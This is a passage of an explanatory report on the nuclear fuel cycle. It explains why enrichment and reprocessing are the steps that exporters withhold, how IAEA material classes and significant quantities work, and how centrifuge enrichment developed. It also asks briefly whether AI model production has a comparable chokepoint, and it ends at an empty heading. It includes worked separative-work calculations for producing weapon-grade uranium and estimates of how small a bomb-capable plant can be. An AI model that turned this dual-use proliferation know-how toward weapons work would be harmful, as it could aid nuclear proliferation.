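# Enrichment and reprocessing as the withheld steps of the nuclear fuel cycle, and whether AI has an equivalent

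## The nuclear fuel cycle and the two steps that yield bomb material

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps involved in producing electricity from uranium ore. The steps are mining, conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, use in a reactor, and storage or reprocessing of the spent fuel. Few countries do all of this themselves. Maden's *A guide*, written for the trade site World Nuclear News, gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Britain and fabricated into fuel in Sweden for a reactor in South Africa.

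Two steps in the fuel cycle, enrichment and reprocessing, can yield the material for a nuclear weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, above its natural 0.7 percent. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can go on to enrich it for bombs. Reprocessing chemically separates uranium and plutonium, the other bomb material, from spent fuel. A reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs, so it is harmless only while no reprocessing plant is available to extract the plutonium. Making the material is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Since the 1970s, the states that export nuclear technology have tried to withhold these two steps while selling most of the rest.

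The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty prohibits neither enrichment nor reprocessing, so suppliers restrict them through their own export policies, including a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards.

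### Isotopes and chain reactions

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight because their nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 is fissile, which means that neutrons of any speed can split it. Each split releases heat and a few more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other atoms, a chain reaction follows.

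Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, but when one of its nuclei absorbs a neutron, two radioactive decays turn that nucleus into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so anyone who wants a usable amount has to make it, normally in a reactor.

Reactors and bombs both run on chain reactions, but they differ largely in how concentrated their fissile material is. Most reactors use water or graphite to slow the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a few percent of it is enough for a steady, controlled reaction. In a bomb there is no time to slow the neutrons, because the reaction has to multiply through the material before the heat blows it apart. If the uranium is nearly all uranium-238, too many neutrons end up in uranium-238 atoms, which do not sustain the reaction.

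Regulators therefore sort uranium by its share of uranium-235. Uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched (HEU). Weapon-grade material is usually above 90 percent. Most power reactors today use fuel of up to 5 percent, according to the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The 20 percent line is partly a convention. SIPRI cites studies that found uranium enriched to more than 10 percent could make a practical weapon, though the IAEA and most regulators have kept the 20 percent line.

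### From the mine to the reactor

The quantities below come from the *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* (2024) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. It gives a material balance for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full output for one year on fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out in a year | Could the output go into a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
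| Mining | Rock | 20,000 to 400,000 tonnes of ore | No |
| Milling | Ore | 249 tonnes of uranium oxide, holding 211 tonnes of uranium | No |
| Conversion | Uranium oxide | 312 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, holding the same 211 tonnes | No |
| Enrichment | Uranium hexafluoride | 24.3 tonnes of uranium at 4.5 percent; about 187 tonnes of depleted uranium | Not at 4.5 percent, but the plant could go on to HEU |
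| Fuel fabrication | Enriched uranium | 27.6 tonnes of uranium dioxide in fuel assemblies | No |
| Reactor | Fresh fuel | 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours; spent fuel with about 280 kg of elements heavier than uranium, mainly plutonium | Not until someone separates the plutonium |
| Storage | Spent fuel | The same fuel, cooler and less radioactive | Not until someone separates the plutonium |
| Reprocessing | Spent fuel | Plutonium, uranium and high-level waste | Yes, the plutonium |

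Uranium is about as common as tin, and more than a dozen countries mine it. Some ores hold as little as 0.1 percent uranium. A mill crushes the ore and leaches out the uranium, usually with sulphuric acid, to produce a powder called yellowcake that is more than 80 percent uranium. Uranium-235 still makes up only 0.7 percent of that uranium, because chemical treatment separates elements, and uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes of the same element. Yellowcake is therefore not bomb material, however much of it a country has. Inspection rules reflect this. The IAEA's full safeguards procedures do not cover mining or ore processing, and begin only when the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel.

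Conversion plants purify the yellowcake and turn most of it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures, because enrichment works on a gas. According to Maden, only five countries convert uranium commercially: Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States. More countries than that have enrichment plants, yet conversion has never carried the same political weight. Although conversion is rare and indispensable, suppliers have less need to withhold it than enrichment, because its output is still natural uranium and a state that holds it has all of the enrichment left to do.

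Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so the plant separates them by their difference in mass, which is about 1 percent. The uranium, in gas form, passes through thousands of fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones towards the middle. Each centrifuge produces one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer, and the plant repeats the separation until the product reaches the level the customer ordered. A year's fuel for the reactor in the table takes about 182,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

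The process that enriches uranium to 5 percent can also enrich it to weapons grade, and the plant's owner chooses the level. Wood and colleagues write that a centrifuge plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce HEU for dozens of weapons a year. HEU can also be diluted into reactor fuel. Russia did this with HEU from its military stocks under an agreement with the United States, and in the period to 2013 that material supplied half of the uranium used for electricity in the United States, according to the World Nuclear Association.

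Fuel fabrication comes next. The work is exacting, but it brings the uranium no closer to bomb material because it doesn't change the enrichment. The plant turns the enriched hexafluoride into oxide powder, presses and bakes the powder into ceramic pellets, and seals the pellets in metal tubes, which it bundles into assemblies for one type of reactor.

Some reactors do not need enriched uranium. The IAEA's *About Nuclear Fuel Cycle* lists pressurised heavy-water reactors, which generally run on natural uranium oxide, and the older Magnox design, which uses natural uranium metal. A country can run such a reactor without access to an enrichment plant, and the spent fuel still contains plutonium. Suppliers therefore could not rely on controlling enrichment alone. In SIPRI's list of the world's reprocessing plants, those classed as purely military are in India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan,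 and all of them process fuel from heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors.

### Why the reactor is not where the line falls

A state that buys a reactor and its fuel does not get material it can readily use in a bomb. The reactor may still seem the natural thing to restrict, because it is the largest and most conspicuous part of the fuel cycle and the chain reaction happens inside it. Fresh fuel is uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, which is too dilute to explode, and only an enrichment plant can enrich it further. Spent fuel contains plutonium, but in a form that nobody can readily use.

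The plutonium is unavoidable because the fuel is 95 percent uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium during about three years of exposure to neutrons. Roughly half of that plutonium then splits inside the reactor, supplying about a third of the energy, and the rest stays in the fuel. Spent fuel is about 96 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 3 percent high-level waste, according to the IAEA's 2011 brochure *The nuclear fuel cycle*. The waste consists largely of fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which make the assemblies so hot and radioactive that operators keep them under water to cool them and shield the staff. The 280 kilograms of plutonium in the table would be enough for dozens of weapons by the IAEA's planning figure, the significant quantity, but it is spread through more than 27 tonnes of ceramic that would kill an unprotected person who came near it.

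Reprocessing removes that protection. The plant cuts up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium, uranium and waste. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so this can be done with ordinary chemistry rather than the painstaking sorting by weight that enrichment requires. The main difficulty is the radiation. Once the plutonium is separated from the fission products, people can handle and move it far more easily.

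Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90 percent plutonium-239. The plutonium in typical power-reactor fuel has only 50 to 60 percent, but SIPRI describes it as usable "even in a first-generation weapon design". Thorium, which some countries would like to use as a fuel, does not avoid the two steps either. In a reactor it turns into uranium-233, which is also a bomb material and stays in the irradiated fuel until someone reprocesses it.

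Countries differ over what to do with spent fuel. In a once-through (or open) cycle, the owner stores it with the aim of eventually burying it deep underground, and the plutonium stays in the fuel. In a closed cycle, the owner reprocesses it and puts part of the recovered material back into reactors, most often as mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Supporters of the closed cycle point out that spent fuel still contains about 96 percent of the original uranium, that the plutonium can replace uranium-235 in new fuel, and that reprocessing leaves a smaller volume of waste. The drawback is that separated plutonium becomes an ordinary industrial good, which one plant packs in cans and ships to another.

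At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU are in weapons or available for them, compared with only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium. Britain, France, Russia and Japan together own about 327 tonnes of civilian plutonium, more than twice that amount. Promises and inspections keep most of the world's separated plutonium out of weapons, since it lacks the kind of physical barrier that protects spent fuel.

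Whether reactors fall on the safe side of the line therefore depends on the fuel going in, as well as on the absence of a reprocessing plant. Some small reactors now in development would use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and studies cited by SIPRI found that a practical weapon was possible in the upper part of that range. Fresh MOX is a clearer exception because it contains plutonium without the radiation of spent fuel. The IAEA classifies it as direct-use material, meaning it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation.

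The radioactivity that helps protect the plutonium in spent fuel fades with time. The IAEA estimates that after 40 years in storage, spent fuel is about a thousandth as radioactive as when it left the reactor. This decay makes the fuel easier to bury, but it also makes the plutonium easier to extract.

Even so, drawing the line at enrichment and reprocessing is more practical than drawing it at the reactor, because most users of nuclear power can do without their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. They can buy enrichment as a service and store their spent fuel. SIPRI lists significant enrichment plants in 14 countries and reprocessing plants in ten. The ten include Britain, which has shut its plants down, and Japan, whose large plant has yet to start. Non-proliferation policy only partly explains these small numbers. Maden points out that enrichment plants are also very expensive and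 work best at large scale, so many countries would have bought the service abroad anyway.

### The production chain of an AI model

An AI model is also made in stages. A developer gathers data, largely text, and buys or rents specialised chips. In a training run, the chips adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Fine-tuning, another and usually much cheaper round of training, changes how the finished model behaves, for instance by making it decline dangerous requests. The developer can keep the weights and sell access through an online service, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone who wants to make bomb material from uranium has to use enrichment or reprocessing, but most people who only want electricity never need to own a plant for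 either. The question for AI is whether any of its stages is similar, so that those who control that stage could withhold it while sharing the rest.

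## Direct-use material and the significant quantity

IAEA inspectors cannot watch all nuclear material equally closely, so the agency sorts it by how much work a state would still have to do to put it in a bomb. For each kind of material, it sets how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect and how quickly they should detect it. The definitions and most of the figures below come from the current (2022) edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The agency uses them to plan inspections, and they also help explain why suppliers worry more about enrichment and reprocessing than about the rest of the fuel cycle.

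### How the IAEA classes material

Direct-use material can be made into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. It includes HEU, uranium-233 and almost all plutonium. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, LEU and thorium are indirect-use material because they must first be enriched or irradiated.

The plutonium in spent fuel counts as direct-use material even before reprocessing, because chemical separation is neither enrichment nor irradiation. The IAEA accounts for this extra work by dividing direct-use material into irradiated material, which contains substantial amounts of fission products, as spent fuel does, and unirradiated material, which does not. Separated plutonium counts as unirradiated, even though it has usually spent years in a reactor, because reprocessing has removed the fission products. According to *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs*, a paper from NTI, an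 American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the "fissile material" needed for a weapon generally refers to what inspectors call unirradiated direct-use material.

The significant quantity of a material is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It differs from a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for material unavoidably lost in processing.

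| Material | Class | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| HEU | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| LEU | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect-use | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

The significant quantity for enriched uranium is measured by its uranium-235 content alone. In reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in nearly 1.7 tonnes of uranium. The unit works because each bomb needs its own material. Since one copy of a model's weights is as useful as a thousand, weights have no equivalent unit.

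### Conversion times and detection goals

The IAEA also estimates the conversion time for each form of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The table lists the current estimates alongside the IAEA's goals for detecting a sudden removal. The goals are from the glossary's 2001 edition, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

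| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds, including fresh MOX | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

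These conversion times assume that the state already has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT commits the IAEA to the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but it gives no figures for "timely" or "significant". After several years of work, an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, notes that the experts offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

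The inspection goal at each plant has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year, and that the plant has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. To meet the timeliness component, they must make enough checks during the year to notice an abrupt removal. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity component when it evaluates the results.

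The classes also affect how inspectors work. An operator normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice otherwise. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or HEU, the rules allow continuous inspection.

The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It has also moved from applying one set of criteria to every plant towards planning inspections for each state as a whole. Roberts (2012) writes in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that the agency did this partly because it rarely met its timeliness goals and could not afford many more or longer inspections.

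### Where material becomes quicker to use

Most steps in the fuel cycle start and end with indirect-use material, which has the longest estimated conversion time, three to twelve months. These steps include mining, conversion, fuel fabrication and enrichment for ordinary reactor fuel. If an enrichment plant enriches uranium past 20 percent, its product is unirradiated direct-use material, and the estimated conversion time drops to a few weeks at most.

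Plutonium leaves the reactor as irradiated direct-use material, which would take one to three months to convert into weapon components. Reprocessing cuts that to between one and three weeks. Enrichment and reprocessing are the only stages of the fuel cycle that move material into the class with the shortest conversion time.

The estimates for the slower classes hold only if the state already has the plants it needs. For a state without a reprocessing plant, the estimate of one to three months for spent fuel is too short because it leaves out the time needed to build the plant. The same is true of the estimate for LEU in a state that cannot enrich. A supplier who refuses to sell these plants therefore makes the real conversion time longer than the IAEA's estimate.

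Inspection gives very little warning for the fastest class. The goal of one month is longer than the conversion times it should match, which Cochran calls puzzling. He argues that even a month would be far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would have to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before governments could put pressure on the state. In *Beyond the Traditional NPT/IAEA Framework*, part of a 1995 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, a former US defence official wanted to limit inspected states to activities "so distant from bomb making that inspections would afford years of warning", which would rule out enrichment and reprocessing. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that states had accepted inspections partly in return for the right to these activities, and that there would have been no NPT if the treaty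 had banned them.

### A year's spent fuel in significant quantities

The 1,000-megawatt reactor described earlier uses fuel containing 24.3 tonnes of uranium each year. The spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so each year's discharge holds roughly 240 kilograms, or 30 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. A reactor this size produces more or less plutonium depending on how the operator runs it. A report reproduced in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium* gives a range of 200 to 300 kilograms a year, or 25 to 37 significant quantities.

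Before reprocessing, all 30 significant quantities are irradiated direct-use material. To obtain one, a state would have to remove about 800 kilograms of intensely radioactive fuel and then reprocess it. The fuel is in assemblies that inspectors can count and identify individually, and the goal is to detect any diversion within three months.

After reprocessing, about 30 significant quantities remain, minus plant losses, but they are now unirradiated direct-use material. The conversion time is one to three weeks if the plutonium is an oxide, and the detection goal is one month. Inspectors have to measure liquids and powders because they can no longer rely on counting assemblies, and in a large plant the measurement error can approach a significant quantity.

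Further enrichment, unlike reprocessing, increases the number of significant quantities. The reactor's fresh fuel contains about 1,090 kilograms of uranium-235, which is between 14 and 15 significant quantities of LEU. A significant quantity of HEU contains a third as much uranium-235, so the same uranium-235 makes up more significant quantities once it is highly enriched. Cochran calculates that one significant quantity of uranium at 20 percent would yield about three significant quantities of weapon-grade HEU, even after enrichment losses. A count of significant quantities therefore means little unless the class of material is also given.

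### Whether the quantities are too high

In August 1994, the NRDC asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU by a factor of about eight. German police had recently seized smuggled nuclear material believed to have come from Russia, and journalists were using those figures to judge how dangerous the seizures were.

*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) makes the full case for lower figures. The IAEA traced its figures to a 1967 United Nations document and assumed that only the established nuclear-weapon states had the techniques to build a weapon with much less material. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known these techniques since around 1950 and that the key information had since become public. They argued that the IAEA should plan for a capable opponent, because safeguards also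 apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. A state could also take material from several places at once, so they wanted the figures set well below the minimum for a weapon. They objected to the allowance for processing losses because a state could recover much of what it lost.

Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, answered in September 1994. He confirmed that the figures came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly, weighing the material's mass and isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had each time found too little reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, even one below the significant quantity, and that the chance rises with the amount.

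IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that "we are in the hands of our member states", which set the benchmarks. He said that lower benchmarks could easily double the annual inspection budget, then $68 million.

Outside experts were divided. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime US government adviser, wanted the plutonium figure at least halved, though he thought the right number was probably between the IAEA's and the NRDC's. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory for two decades, opposed the change. He said that skilled designers could manage with less, but that it was not clear terrorists could, and that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". Mark's objection is weaker for safeguards, because they exist to detect diversion by states.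 Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American arm of a British reprocessing company, accused the NRDC of trying to shut down the industry by making its plants too expensive to run.

Lower figures would have changed inspection considerably. Stores too small to hold a significant quantity under the existing rules would need closer attention, since a state could combine material from several of them. Plants that handle plutonium as powder would have to account for it more precisely. Cochran and Paine give the simplified example of a small fuel plant where some plutonium stays in the equipment every year and the operator can only estimate how much. Under the existing figure, the uncertainty would become a serious concern after about five years. Under their lower figure, it would become one within a year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment.

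The IAEA never lowered its significant quantities, and its 2022 glossary still gives the same values. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that just halving the plutonium figure, to the level the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often. He considers the IAEA chronically underfunded, which makes any change politically charged. Roberts reports that even with the values unchanged, the number of significant quantities under safeguards increased fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days stayed roughly the same.

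The NRDC had the stronger technical argument, at least in saying that the figures were too high, which the IAEA's own spokesman conceded. The figures are best read as Pellaud's letter defended them, as a compromise between risk and cost. Journalists and officials nevertheless use them to convert stocks of material, including Iran's enriched uranium, into numbers of bombs, and the results may well be too low. The dispute does not affect the case for singling out enrichment and reprocessing, which rests on the classes of material and their conversion times. If anything, lower figures would strengthen that case, because plants that handle plutonium in bulk would become even harder to inspect.

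### Reactor-grade plutonium

The plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, with its lower share of plutonium-239, is called reactor-grade. There has been considerable debate over whether it is suitable for a weapon, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The IAEA applies the same 8 kilograms and the same conversion times to all plutonium, except material that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope used in long-lasting power sources, but it classifies uranium by its mix of isotopes.

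Both sides accept that weapon designers would prefer weapon-grade plutonium, but the IAEA's classification depends on whether a state could use reactor-grade plutonium at all. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two issues. The report reproduced by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility calls reactor-grade plutonium less desirable but agrees with SIPRI that a state could use it. Since the significant quantity covers any material for which the possibility of making an explosive "cannot be excluded", taking reactor-grade plutonium out of the class would require showing that it is unusable, not just inferior.

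If the IAEA created a separate, slower class for reactor-grade plutonium, a plant that reprocessed only ordinary power-reactor fuel would no longer produce material in the fastest class. Suppliers would then have much less reason to withhold such a plant, even though its owner could also use it to reprocess fuel that had spent less time in a reactor and so contained plutonium closer to weapon-grade.

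## Uranium enrichment

The same machines can enrich uranium for a power programme or a weapons programme, because the plant's owner chooses how far to enrich. In August 1960 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both civilian and military nuclear work, told a congressional committee that a plant of 10,000 centrifuges could make reactor fuel or, after "changing the plumbing", highly enriched uranium for weapons. Burr (2015) describes the hearing in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive.

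How much an enrichment plant could contribute to a weapons programme depends on its annual enrichment capacity. The industry measures this capacity in separative work units (SWU), which can also be used to calculate how much of the work needed to produce weapon-grade uranium has already been done in making ordinary reactor fuel.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant turns its feed, usually natural uranium, into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails. Call the three masses F, P and T, and the share of uranium-235 in each f, p and t. No uranium disappears on the way, and no uranium-235 does either, so two balances hold:

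F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

With masses in kilograms, the separative work in SWU is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Paul Dirac introduced the value function, V, in unpublished British war work in 1941. Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls developed it a year later, and *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein 2009) retraces their reasoning. Enrichment separates unlike molecules, so effort spent on two molecules of the same kind achieves nothing. The number of unlike pairs is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the fraction of uranium-235, and this is tiny in natural uranium, where x is 0.7 percent. Fuchs and Peierls therefore used a function whose second derivative is 1/[x(1 − x)]². By this measure, separating a kilogram of uranium into two streams with a given small difference in concentration takes about 30 times as much work for natural uranium as for uranium at 4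 percent.

Bernstein, a physicist, doubts that the argument about pairs describes a centrifuge, which acts on molecules one at a time. "I cannot explain what I do not understand," he writes of this step. The industry still uses the function, which works well for comparing enrichment jobs. It does not directly measure energy, since the same separative work can take fifty times as much electricity in one kind of plant as in another.

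The operator must also decide how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails hold 0.25 percent. If they hold 0.20 percent, it takes 8.9 SWU but only 9.4 kilograms of natural uranium. Any figure in SWU therefore needs to come with the tails level.

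### Bomb material from a reactor-sized plant

The example below assumes natural uranium containing 0.711 percent uranium-235 and tails containing 0.3 percent. The bomb material is one significant quantity of HEU, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The reactor takes 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent each year.

| | One significant quantity of HEU | A year's fuel for one large reactor |
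|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 kg at 90 percent | 20 tonnes at 4 percent |
| Natural uranium needed | 6.1 tonnes | 180 tonnes |
| Tails | 6.0 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| Work per kilogram of product | 193 SWU | 5.3 SWU |
| Total work | about 5,400 SWU | about 105,000 SWU |

The value function is 4.869 for the feed, 5.771 for the tails, 2.924 for uranium enriched to 4 percent and 1.758 for uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing one significant quantity therefore takes 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 SWU. A plant just large enough to fuel one reactor, at 105,000 SWU a year, could produce about twenty significant quantities a year.

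A reactor that takes 23 tonnes of fuel a year at 4 percent needs about 121,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association now gives 140,000 for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, because operators have moved to richer fuel. The reactor described at the start of this report needs 182,000, since its fuel is at 4.5 percent and its tails hold only about 0.22 percent. Making HEU also takes more work at that tails level, about 6,100 SWU per significant quantity, so a plant with a capacity of 182,000 SWU could make about thirty significant quantities a year. All these estimates are based on capacity alone and leave out processing losses and the time needed to convert the plant.

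Most of the work comes early. To make the 27.8 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, the plant does about 3,980 SWU of work in getting to 4 percent and only about 1,380 in going from there to 90 percent. So about 74 percent of the work is complete when the uranium is at the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and at 20 percent, the top of the LEU range, about 92 percent is. (The split treats the material left over from the later stage as natural uranium, returned to stock.)

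The amount of material also shrinks along the way. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. By the time the uranium is enriched to 4 percent, the plant has removed most of the uranium-238 and has little material left to process. *Another Dirac* (2010) compares natural uranium, reactor-grade uranium and uranium at the LEU limit as feed for HEU, and the work required falls steeply from one to the next. A stock of reactor fuel in a form the plant can take therefore greatly affects estimates of breakout time, the time a state would need to make one weapon's worth of material.

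By the same figures, a weapons programme could make one significant quantity a year with about a twentieth of the enrichment capacity needed for one reactor. The January 2026 edition of the WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* lists nominal capacities of 5,000 SWU a year for the enrichment plant at Kahuta in Pakistan and 8,000 for the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Either plant is about the right size to supply a small arsenal but too small to keep a large power reactor running. France's Georges Besse II plant, by comparison, has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year.

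### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

In the first decades of the nuclear age, few countries had enrichment plants because the plants were so large and expensive. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and pass through slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas so little that it has to go through about 1,400 stages, each with its own compressor, to reach 3 or 4 percent uranium-235.

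This took an enormous amount of electricity. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that enrichment used 7 percent of American electricity at the height of the Cold War. France's first large plant, at Tricastin, used most of the output of the four reactors next to it. Few states could afford such a plant, and building one in secret would have been very difficult.

Centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 2,500 for diffusion. For the reactor in the example, enriching a year's fuel by diffusion would use about 3 percent of the electricity the reactor generates, and by centrifuge less than 0.1 percent. Centrifuge plants are also economical at a smaller scale, and an owner can start with a few machines and add more. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment. The output of each Urenco machine rose from 1 SWU a year or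 less to nearly 100 by 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

Commercial operators gave up diffusion because of its cost. Electricity made up 70 percent of production costs at the last big American plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. That plant closed in 2013, a year after the French one. All enrichment plants now operating use centrifuges.

This lowered the price of nuclear fuel but made it harder to limit who could enrich uranium. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could cost perhaps as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school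 cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

### The warnings of 1960

American officials saw the danger of centrifuges before anyone had built a commercial plant. In 1954, at Washington's urging, the authorities in occupied West Germany stopped a German firm from selling three centrifuges to Brazil, but Brazil obtained them a few years later. The machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to make enough HEU for a bomb.

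By 1960 the centrifuge had improved. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had worked on it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, was reproducing his design at the University of Virginia. That February the AEC's research director told officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments that a plant making 500 kilograms of HEU a year would be fairly cheap and that 20 countries could build one.

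The best-known warning came from Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the AEC. In a study completed that month and later declassified (National Security Archive, 2012), it concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant with enough output for a few weapons would "not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about five years to start producing HEU, and a country such as Israel or Brazil about six and a half. A non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need eight years and help from a more advanced country, and would have trouble keeping the plant completely secret. A small centrifuge plant would need about 4 megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or even thousands.

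The estimates were partly conjecture. Union Carbide had seen no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges linked together, and HEU production would require large numbers of them. A company team of no more than 15 people then built its own centrifuges and ran a linked set of them within 15 months. Even so, Union Carbide lengthened its estimates in 1964, to eight years for an advanced industrial country and about nine for the middle group, or five and seven years respectively if they knew something of the American work.

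Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, a member of the congressional committee for atomic energy, warned that centrifuges had put weapon-grade material "within the reach of not just a few but of many nations", as Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported.

The United States responded with secrecy, and by early 1961 it had an informal understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify new centrifuge research. British experts pointed out that enough had already been published to build an inefficient plant that could still make HEU. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but that "it is worth trying". In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Urenco's designs, and the technology later spread from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

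Kemp thinks Union Carbide was right that a plant would not be too difficult to build, citing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Iran's experience is a reason for some caution. Wood and colleagues write that Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not report producing even minute quantities of LEU from a complete set of linked machines until 2006. It had suspended enrichment for part of that time, but 19 years is still about twice Union Carbide's longest estimate. One slow programme does not refute Kemp's claim about what states could manage, but it does suggest that controls and pressure can delay a programme even when they cannot stop a state from acquiring the technology.

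### Why few countries need a plant

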